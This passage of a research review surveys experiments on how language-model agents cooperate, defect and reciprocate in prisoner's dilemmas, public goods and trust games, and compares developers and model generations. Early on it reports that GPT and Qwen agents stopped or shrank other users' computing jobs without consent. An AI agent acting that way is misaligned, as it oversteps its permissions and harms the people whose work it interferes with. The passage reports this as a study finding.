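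People were more accepting of agents that enforce fairness. In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged a model's rejection of an unfair offer to be about as appropriate as a person's. Li and Shirado found that reasoning made models less willing to punish a partner, so users might not want this change either.

Groups can also do badly when each user has their own agent, even if none of the agents is especially selfish. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent coordinate for everyone. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a medical clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for merging code before a release.

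In the computing scenarios, researchers' agents shared a budget too small for all their jobs. Teams that could not exchange messages achieved 7 per cent of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5. With messages, teams achieved 30 and 12 per cent, and a single coordinator achieved 64 and 32 per cent.

Much of the loss looks like poor coordination. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. The idle agents were not pursuing their users' interests at anyone else's expense. In the booking scenarios, agents often finalised an order before a colleague's message had reached them. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings and blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the colleague's request in 73 per cent of runs, compared with 46 per cent in reruns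 without the block.

Some behaviour did resemble a social dilemma. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because the agents removed less important work. The experiment did not compare models with and without reasoning, so it does not support any of the three accounts over the others. It does show that a poor result for a group is weak evidence that the agents are selfish.

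### Partners that reason in the same way

If reasoning models defect to get the highest payoff, a good selfish argument for cooperating should change their choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested one such argument in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told models to maximise their own points and gave them a percentage for how similar the other player's decision-making was to theirs.

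The game paid 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Suppose that the partner makes the same choice as the model with probability *s*. Otherwise it decides independently and cooperates with probability *q*. The expected payoffs are then

cooperating: 2*s* + 2(1 − *s*)*q*

defecting: *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 + 2*q*)

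The difference is 2*s* − 1 for any *q*, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever the similarity is above 50 per cent. At 100 per cent, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation has twice the payoff.

Philosophers disagree about whether this argument is sound. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that indicates the best expected outcome, so a player should treat its own cooperation as evidence that a similar partner will cooperate. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects. The player cannot affect its partner's choice, and defecting earns one point more whatever the partner does. A careful reasoner that follows causal decision theory could therefore defect even against a perfect copy of itself.

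When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected when told the similarity score was 0 per cent, and always cooperated once it reached a level between 60 and 80 per cent: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. GPT-4o, the oldest model, both cooperated and defected at every level, and became only slightly more cooperative as similarity rose.

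Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent. It cooperated most, at 70 per cent, when the similarity was 80 per cent, and not at all when it was 100 per cent. Some of its answers included the argument that two identical reasoners would both recognise defection as the dominant strategy. The same argument appeared in GPT-5.4 mini's answers. On this causal view, reasoning about a copy can lead to defection. When Kundu and colleagues added that the score came from a particular benchmark, Claude's cooperation rose with similarity and stayed high from about 60 per cent similarity.

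Only Gemini was tested at different levels of reasoning effort. At all four settings, it defected at low similarity and cooperated at high similarity. At the highest setting, it switched sharply from always defecting to always cooperating around the 50 per cent threshold, while at low effort it mixed its choices over a wider range. More reasoning brought its choices closer to the formula without making it more or less cooperative in general. The lowest setting also dropped the request for written reasoning, so both the effort level and the prompt changed in that comparison. With only ten samples per condition, small differences between settings are uncertain.

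Changing the payoffs gave a similar result. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit to the partner (*b*) from 2 points to 5 and left the cost of cooperating (*c*) at 1, the similarity threshold fell to 20 per cent, and several models began to cooperate at lower similarity. In general, the condition for cooperating is *s* × *b* > *c*, where *s* is similarity. The condition has the same form for a player who values others' points at *w* times its own, so choices alone would not distinguish a selfish model facing a near-copy from a model that cares about its partner.

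The models' written reasoning helps distinguish the two. Another language model searched it for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was common at every similarity level. The argument that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of cases. Maximising the total for both players rarely appeared. These reasons fit the payoff results and the goal in the prompt, though written reasons are not always the cause of a choice.

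Other results are harder to explain by calculation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses, which don't predict how a partner will play. Gemma almost stopped cooperating when the prompt expressed the same information as a percentage of difference. The word "similar" alone seems to encourage some models to cooperate.

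The models also cooperated less in a public goods game with three players, although the formula still gives a threshold of 50 per cent. At that level, an average of one partner will copy the player, which is enough to cover the cost of contributing, even though the chance that both will is only 25 per cent if they do so independently. Gemini cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60 per cent. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating entirely.

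### Whether the goal or the weight changed

The similarity experiment partly supports the goal account, because most of the models pursued their assigned goal of maximising their own points even when that led them to cooperate. It cannot rule out the weight account, because the prompt gave the models little freedom to value their partner's points. Li and Shirado's prompts did give models that freedom, and their dictator game, which requires no calculation or guess about a partner, offers the best chance of distinguishing the two accounts.

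OpenAI's o1 fits the goal account. It probably gave half in most trials but sometimes kept everything, as if it occasionally treated the game as a matter of scoring points. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit, because it steadily gave a little over a quarter, and a model that only maximised its own payoff would give nothing. R1's gifts are better explained by a reduced but still positive weight on the other player's payoff, provided that the model also had an aversion to very unequal outcomes. Reasoning may therefore have lowered giving in different ways in the two models, although R1's different training may also explain its smaller gifts.

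## Repeated games: reciprocity, memory and the last round

In one-shot games, a player who calculates well and a player who cares little about others both defect. Repeated games can distinguish them, because even a purely selfish player may earn more by cooperating when the same partners are likely to meet again. A model that reasons well about its own payoff should therefore cooperate more.

### When cooperation pays

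Suppose that two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and that after each round there is a probability δ of another. Both use grim trigger, the strategy GPT-4 followed in the experiments of Akata and colleagues: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for good. A player who always cooperates can expect to earn

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A player who defects at once gets T in that round and P in every later one:

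T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating earns at least as much when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is that gain plus the loss per later round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At a continuation probability of 0.9, cooperating earns an expected 30 points and defecting earns 14. At 0.25, cooperating earns 4 and defecting about 5.3.

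Above the threshold, a selfish player can cooperate but does not have to. If the partner always defects, the best reply is still to defect, so the choice also depends on what a player expects of its partner.

The one-round calculations that *SODE* found in reasoning models ignore later rounds. In a 30-round game, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, let *p* be the chance that its partner would cooperate and calculated that cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 4*p* + 1. It defected because 4*p* + 1 is always larger, without considering how its choice would affect *p* in later rounds.

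Players who know which round is last have no selfish reason to cooperate in it, because δ is zero in that round. Backward induction extends this argument to every earlier round.

This argument only works if each player expects the other to follow it. Against a partner who plays grim trigger throughout a ten-round game, the best reply is to cooperate nine times and then defect. That earns 32 points, compared with 30 for always cooperating and 14 for always defecting. People do not fully follow the argument either. In the human experiments cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cooperation declined over the game but was usually still between 10 and 20 per cent in the final round.

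It therefore matters whether experimenters tell the players when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of their valid decisions over 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The first version of the paper treated this as a departure from backward induction, but a correction withdrew that comparison because the models had not been told when the game would end.

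### Responses to the chance of another round

If models weigh the future in this way, they should cooperate less when the game is more likely to end. Experienced human players do, according to research that Liu and colleagues cite. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model what it would do in the first round and after every possible outcome of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times. They then told the models that the game had a 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent chance of ending after each round.

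GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason by default, cooperated less as the game became more likely to end. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 did not change, and GPT-4o changed in no clear direction. At all four ending probabilities, the chance of another round was at least 0.5, the minimum at which two grim trigger players could cooperate. GPT-5 and Gemini adjusted to the probability, but their strategies were never Nash equilibria, whereas Llama's unchanging grim trigger was one in all four cases.

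The researchers also varied *x*, the amount a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating. Each player got 10 if both cooperated and *x* if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 + *x* and the cooperator got nothing. With these payoffs, the threshold is *x*/10. GPT-5 was forgiving when *x* was low and came close to always defecting when *x* was very high. Claude kept the same strategy until *x* reached 10, where mutual cooperation is no better for the players than mutual defection.

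When Pal and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to maximise their own points, the effect was larger than that of many of these changes. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defected almost every time, although the game still had several rounds. GPT-5 and Llama continued to cooperate with partners who cooperated. Some models therefore seem to interpret a selfish goal as applying only to the current round.

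Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested models in seven tournaments against ten fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well had more copies in the next phase while the others had fewer. After each round, a match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending. Only the 75 per cent chance puts the probability of continuing, 25 per cent, below the threshold.

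Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and adapted to different conditions. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile populations, where doing so badly hurt their results. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated more than OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and still did better when the two played each other. These differences do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the researchers prompted every model to reason before each move and ran each main condition only once.

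One of their examples shows how reasoning about a partner can go wrong. A Gemini model played against a version of tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten, in a game with a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round. In the fourth round, Gemini noted that its opponent had cooperated once and defected twice, and it defected because the opponent seemed likely to defect again. But this opponent always starts by cooperating and defects only after the other player has defected. Gemini must have defected in the first two rounds, so the defections it took as evidence of hostility were retaliation for its own.

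It also gave the 25 per cent chance of the game ending after each round as a reason to think short-term. Against plain tit-for-tat, cooperating from then on would have earned an expected 9 points, even if the opponent defected in the next round, compared with 4 for continued mutual defection.

### Generous and extortionate partners

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared older models with reasoning models in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. The older models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and the reasoning models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. The prompts described two investment projects, green and blue, without calling either one cooperative. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 2, which again give a threshold of 0.5.

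The researchers told the models that they were playing people online, but each partner followed a script. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and sometimes forgave defection. An extortionate partner cooperated just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the model, but never let the model come out ahead. Before the game, the researchers described the partner's reputation as cooperative, competitive or unknown. After each round, they showed the model a picture of the partner's face, with an expression that suggested cooperative intentions, competitive ones or neither.

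These choices made 18 combinations. The researchers ran each one 39 times with every older model and ten times with every reasoning model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56.7 per cent of decisions, GPT-5.2 in 54.4 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in 52.3 per cent. Among the older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, 56.8 per cent, and GPT-4o the lowest, 42.9 per cent. The reasoning models therefore cooperated at least as much overall, but their choices depended more on the partner's behaviour:

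| Partner | Older models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| Extortionate | about 20–26% (recalculated) | 17.7% |
| Cooperative reputation | 58.5% | 61.9% |
| Competitive reputation | 33.4% | 41.5% |

The published figure for older models with extortionate partners is 33.4 per cent, the same as for partners with a competitive reputation. This is probably a copying error. Half of the combinations had a generous partner and half an extortionate one, so the overall average should be midway between the figures for those two types. Based on the averages for reputation and facial expression, the overall average is between about 47 and 50 per cent, which implies 20 to 26 per cent for extortionate partners. The analysis of older models also included people from an earlier experiment, so these averages may not describe the models alone.

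The reasoning models cooperated 54 per cent of the time on average, but nearly always with generous partners and rarely with extortionate ones. They were not simply maximising their points, because in a long game a player earns more by cooperating with an extortionist, even though the extortionist gains more. When the partner's reputation was cooperative or unknown, tit-for-tat was the simple rule that best described all three models' play against extortionists.

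*SODE* found a similar difference among small open models. Its three reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more with generous partners than with extortionate ones, while its two instruction-tuned models cooperated almost equally with both. Llama-3.1-8B was more likely to cooperate after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

The reasoning models in *SODE* also varied in how much they reciprocated. The difference between their cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones was 53 points for Qwen3-8B but 2 for Olmo 3 Think. The prompt that emphasised the long term widened Qwen's gap to 80 points, so the model could already reciprocate but did not always do so.

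The comparison in de Melo and colleagues cannot show that reasoning caused the difference between the two groups, because the newer models also differ in training data, size and safety training. The researchers also asked the reasoning models to explain every decision, but asked the older models to do so only in a separate, smaller set of runs. Writing reasons changed GPT-4o's choices considerably in one-shot games, so this request could have affected these results too.

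### A game in which cooperation is also the selfish choice

de Melo and colleagues also tested the main prediction of the calculation account, by changing the payoffs to make a harmony game:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8 | 7 |
| Defect | 7 | 3 |

Cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, so the partner's reputation, strategy and facial expression should not matter. The reasoning models cooperated in every round of every run. The older models cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and often copied what their partner did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once defected on the premise that defecting guaranteed at least 7 points, when it could earn as little as 3.

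This is good evidence for the calculation account, and it changes how to interpret the older models' behaviour in other games. An older model that defects even when cooperation would earn it more is not defecting out of selfishness, and some of its cooperation in a real dilemma may come from copying its partner or misreading the payoffs. The reasoning models were run once per combination and the older models five times, but a 40-point difference is too large for this to matter much.

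The improvement did not depend on long reasoning. With thinking effort set to its minimum, the reasoning models still cooperated in every round except one, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 defected to pressure an extortionate partner. Training may therefore have improved their understanding of payoffs even when they reason only briefly. But reasoning training alone did not ensure full cooperation, since six open models, including versions of Kimi and Qwen with thinking, fell short of it in this game.

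### The last round

The 20-round games had a known end, so cooperation in the last round could not bring any later reward. Adding up the published counts gives these cooperation rates for that round against generous partners:

| Player | Cooperative reputation | Unknown reputation | Competitive reputation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57% | 53% | 47% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
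| GPT-4o | 98% | 98% | 19% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 71% | 65% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (reasoning) | 87% | 67% | 30% | 61% |

GPT-5.2 always defected, even when it predicted that its partner would probably cooperate, so fear of exploitation does not explain its choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash responded to the partner's reputation, and also to the partner's expression when the reputation was unknown or competitive. When the partner had a competitive reputation, Gemini cooperated in five of ten games if the partner looked cooperative and in none if the partner looked competitive.

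The last round is close to a one-shot game, except that the players have 19 rounds of shared history. If the partner cooperates, a player who also cooperates gives up 2 points and adds 3 to the partner's total. This is worthwhile only if the player values each of the partner's points at least two thirds as much as its own. GPT-5.2's choices are consistent with a lower weight, including zero, while Claude's are consistent with a weight at least that high or with a rule of returning cooperation whatever the payoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6 understood the payoffs in the harmony game, so its cooperation is unlikely to result from a failure to calculate.

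GPT-5 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in experiments by Pal and colleagues. When they told five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated for nine and defected in the tenth, whichever model it played. The other four, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, cooperated in every round. When the researchers said the game would last at least ten rounds, all five cooperated throughout. Some of the 25 models in the study of competitive rationality also mostly cooperated to the end.

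None of the five models followed backward induction all the way to defecting in the first round. In each game against another model, GPT-5's reasoning led it to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, so it earned 32 points and its partner 27. This was the best reply to partners who would have cooperated until someone defected.

### How much of the past the players see

In theory, players need some record of the past to reward and punish each other, and a longer record should not hurt. *The Memory Curse* tested this on seven open models in four games of up to 500 rounds, with copies of the same model playing each other. The researchers prompted the models to maximise their long-run total and told them there was a 99 per cent chance of another round. They varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80, and whether the models had to write out their reasoning or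 give only a decision.

Two of the games were a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The third was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, so each has a reason to undercut the other. Naming 5 counts as cooperation. The fourth was a version of the trust game in which the investor and the partner choose at the same time.

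With written reasoning, cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, it stayed at 95 per cent or above. The prisoner's dilemma was mostly unaffected, since five of the seven models cooperated almost every time whether they saw two rounds or 80. The exceptions were Mistral-7B, which declined slightly, and GPT-OSS-20B, which fell from 92.1 to 20.6 per cent. Averaging the published rates over the seven models gives:

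| Game | No history: with / without reasoning | 2 rounds: with / without reasoning | 80 rounds: with / without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 43% / 97% | 98% / 100% | 87% / 89% |
| Public goods game | 14% / 49% | 78% / 75% | 51% / 56% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 31% / 57% | 74% / 64% | 39% / 57% |
| Trust game | 4% / 3% | 58% / 62% | 23% / 40% |
| All four | 23% / 52% | 77% / 75% | 50% / 60% |

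Without history, players cannot punish a defection, so each round is in effect a one-shot game. In that condition, written reasoning more than halved cooperation, as it did for GPT-4o in Li and Shirado's one-shot game. With two rounds of history, players can punish defection, and the models that wrote out their reasoning cooperated slightly more than those that did not. So far, these results match what a selfish player who calculates well would do.

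The fall in cooperation as the visible record grows from two rounds to 80 doesn't fit that explanation, because a longer record makes punishment easier and the chance of another round stays at 99 per cent. One possible reason for the fall is that the models sometimes defect at random, and a long record keeps each defection visible. Grim trigger supports cooperation in theory, but a single defection ends that cooperation permanently, whereas a player who sees only two rounds will soon forget the defection.

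In the trust game, the researchers kept 80 rounds in view but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the record's content matters, not just its length. In another test, they paired a player who saw two rounds with one who saw 80. The player with the longer record cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout.

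The evidence that reasoning makes the decline worse is more mixed. The researchers emphasise the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most. For example, when Llama 3.3 could see 80 rounds, it cooperated in every round of the trust game without written reasoning and in only 6.9 per cent of rounds with it. But when Gemma 3 could see the same number of rounds, it never contributed to the public good without reasoning and contributed 53 per cent of the time with it. Across all models and games, written reasoning lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points.

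The no-reasoning results for three rounds of history also look odd. They often differ sharply from those for two and five rounds and are closer to the results with reasoning, so the researchers may have mixed up the two conditions in the three-round results. Another problem is that the two GPT-OSS models are reasoning models and may have reasoned before answering even when the prompt asked only for a decision.

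The written reasoning may help explain the decline. Words about trust and cooperation became rarer as the history grew, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common. To test whether thinking about the future would help, the researchers trained Mistral-7B to imitate reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent in that game and from 34.8 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which was not part of the training.

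However, 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate more than it learned to think ahead. The result still shows that a little supervised fine-tuning on one game can change a model's choices in others. Liu and colleagues later examined how sensitivity to history changes between training stages.

### Arrangements that restore cooperation

Repetition is only one way to make cooperation pay. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared it with three others in the same four kinds of game. They proved that all of them can, in principle, support full cooperation between selfish players:

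- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see the new partner's past choices. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them. In a prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Delegating then never earns less than defecting.
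- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on their choices. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a rule that a defector must pay a cooperator 2 points makes cooperation the dominant strategy.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. The continuation probability of 0.8 was high enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in every game. The threshold is 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 0.25 in the traveller's dilemma, and 0.625 in the trust game for the player who can keep the return.

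The prompts told every model to maximise its own points. Without any of these arrangements, nearly all the models defected almost every time, including Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning off and a non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, in about half of its decisions in three of the games and about a fifth in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that newer non-reasoning models may defect because developers now train them on reasoning written by other models. The instruction to maximise points may also be a reason, since it made several models defect in Pal and colleagues' experiments.

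The table gives each model's average payoff when it played with all six models. Zero is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 13 | −13 | 9 |
| Repetition | 59 | 62 | 59 | 63 | 65 | 50 | 54 |
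| Reputation | 32 | 38 | 33 | 28 | 20 | 34 | 40 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23 | 27 | 28 | 15 | 9 | 26 | 32 |
| Mediation | 70 | 86 | 76 | 87 | 85 | 24 | 58 |
| Contracts | 80 | 56 | 83 | 106 | 114 | 45 | 78 |

These scores measure earnings, not cooperation rates. A model can score above 100 under contracts by receiving payments from the others. GPT-4o's negative score without any arrangement means others exploited it. Contracts and mediation worked best overall, but GPT-4o gained little from mediation because it often failed to delegate, even when it recognised that delegating was the better choice.

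Reputation worked poorly, and the fuller record made it worse. The models often wrote that they were unsure what their partners intended, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history yet. *SODE* reports better results for reputation in single-round games with small open models. Its reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-reputation partners than with low-reputation ones, against 37 for its instruction-tuned models. Without reputation information, the reasoning models cooperated 60 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned models 20 per cent, the reverse of Li and Shirado's result.

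Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most. The average score rose to 99 under repetition and to about 100 under mediation and contracts, but fell to 2 without any arrangement. Exploitable models such as GPT-4o became less common, which left fewer opportunities for the models that exploited them. The simulation changed only how common each of the six models was, so it shows which existing strategies do well but not what training for higher payoffs would produce.

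The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on and off, which makes it the cleanest comparison in the study. It defected almost every time in both settings when nothing gave it an incentive to cooperate, and its scores under repetition and mediation differed by only 2 points between the two settings. With reasoning on, it seldom mentioned the common good and mostly justified its choices by its own payoff, as the other models did.

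## Differences between developers and between model generations

Most studies of repeated games compared fewer than ten models, so it is hard to tell whether differences between them come from reasoning, the developer or the model's age. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Felipe Affonso, covers 25 models from seven developers. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and turning thinking on hardly changed them.

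### 25 models in 38 games

Ten of the 38 games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The others measured coordination, bidding, bargaining, trust, fairness, risk-taking and strategic reasoning. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds. Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, and varied both the letters and their order, so a habit of picking the first option would not look like cooperation.

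Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials per pairing. The nine more expensive models played only the scripted strategies, once per setting.

| Model | Opponents | Cooperation rate | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | scripts | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
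| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | scripts | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | scripts | 70.4% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | scripts | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | models, scripts | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | scripts | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | scripts | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | models, scripts | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | models, scripts | 49.4% | 70.7% | 7.4% |
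| GPT-5.4 | scripts | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | models, scripts | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking on | models, scripts | 39.3% | 67.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | models, scripts | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| Ministral 14B | models, scripts | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | models, scripts | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | scripts | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
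| DeepSeek-V3 | models, scripts | 31.0% | 54.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | models, scripts | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | models, scripts | 26.5% | 50.1% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.3 | scripts | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | models, scripts | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | models, scripts | 15.1% | 35.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | models, scripts | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
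| GPT-5 Mini | models, scripts | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | models, scripts | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The models were much more alike in other games. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic reasoning, compared with about 0.5 when calculated from the cooperation rates in the table. Affonso suggests that models learn to play competently from mathematical and logical text that all developers use, while each developer's own later training shapes cooperation.

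The cooperation rate is an average over quite different games, some of which are doubtful measures of cooperation. In one, players harvest from a shared stock that collapses if they take more than 70 units in total. Each player's payoff is what they harvest, so the group does best by taking exactly 70, and taking less helps nobody. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 7 and the other player gets 0, while each gets 3 if both cooperate. Two players who take turns defecting would average 3.5 each, more than they would get by always cooperating, but would count as cooperating only half the time.

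### What the opponents contributed

The two groups of models cannot be compared directly, because most models cooperate far more with a cooperative opponent. Opus 4.6 had just seen its opponent cooperate in 72 per cent of the rounds after the first, compared with 50 per cent for Haiku 4.5, which also met models that almost always defect. If *q* is the share of rounds that follow an opponent's cooperation, the expected cooperation rate is

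*q* × (rate after cooperation) + (1 − *q*) × (rate after defection)

If *q* were one half for both models, Opus would cooperate about 49 per cent of the time and Haiku about 37 per cent, reducing the gap from 32 points to 12. This probably overcorrects, because opponents such as tit-for-tat cooperate more when the model does, so some of the friendlier treatment Opus received resulted from its own cooperation. Still, a good part of the difference that Affonso attributes to Anthropic's more capable models may come from the opponents they faced.

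Differences in opponents do not fully explain the wide range, since cooperation still ran from 1.5 to 56.8 per cent among the 16 models that played each other. Haiku came fourth in that group, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Anthropic's lead comes entirely from its four larger models, which were clearly the most cooperative of the nine that played only against scripts.

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation but did not test this formally. The developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in the published cooperation rates of the 25 models. But with seven developers and only 25 models, even assigning the developers' names at random would account for 25 per cent on average.

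### Trends across generations

Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. Among the even smaller Nano models, it fell from 15.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 1.5 for GPT-5. Cooperation rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent for version 2.0 to 28.5 for 2.5 and 56.8 for 3. These are the most reliable trends in the study because all of these models faced the same kinds of opponents.

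Affonso's figure of a 33-fold decline in cooperation for OpenAI compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, so it mixes a change of generation with a change of size. Size probably matters. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about a tournament of more than 100 models, reports that larger models defected less than smaller ones in the same series. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, defection rose from about 50 to 94 per cent of decisions, which is less than double. Affonso wrongly warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often.

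Neither trend holds for the larger models. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 53.7 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 23.0 per cent for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4 per cent for GPT-5.4. The rate for Google's models fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of these models had only 56 to 90 trials, so the estimates are uncertain by about 6 to 10 percentage points either way.

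How much a developer's models cooperate can change quickly. In the tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran in 2025, Google's models were ruthless and OpenAI's kept cooperating. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* gives Gemini's cooperation rate as 2.2 per cent in the tournament where each match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round. A year later, this pattern had nearly reversed in the two companies' small models.

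The newest small models from both companies rarely cooperate after an opponent defects. GPT-4o Mini cooperated after 18.3 per cent of its opponents' defections, and GPT-5 Mini after 2.8 per cent. For Gemini, the rate fell from 11.1 per cent in 2.5 Flash to 0.3 per cent in 3 Flash. A study covered in PsyPost's *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* similarly found that earlier models cooperated more but were easier to exploit, while later ones were more selective about whom they cooperated with.

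### Three ways of playing the last round

Affonso sorts models into three types by how they played the tenth and last round:

- **Terminal cooperators** still cooperated more than half the time. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9 per cent of last rounds, Opus 4.5 in 56.3 and Sonnet 4.6 in 58.9.
- **Strategic exploiters** cooperated until the end approached and then defected. Gemini 3 Pro went from 54.1 per cent in the ninth round to zero in the tenth.
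- **Unconditional defectors** hardly cooperated at any point. GPT-5 Nano never exceeded 2.7 per cent in any round.

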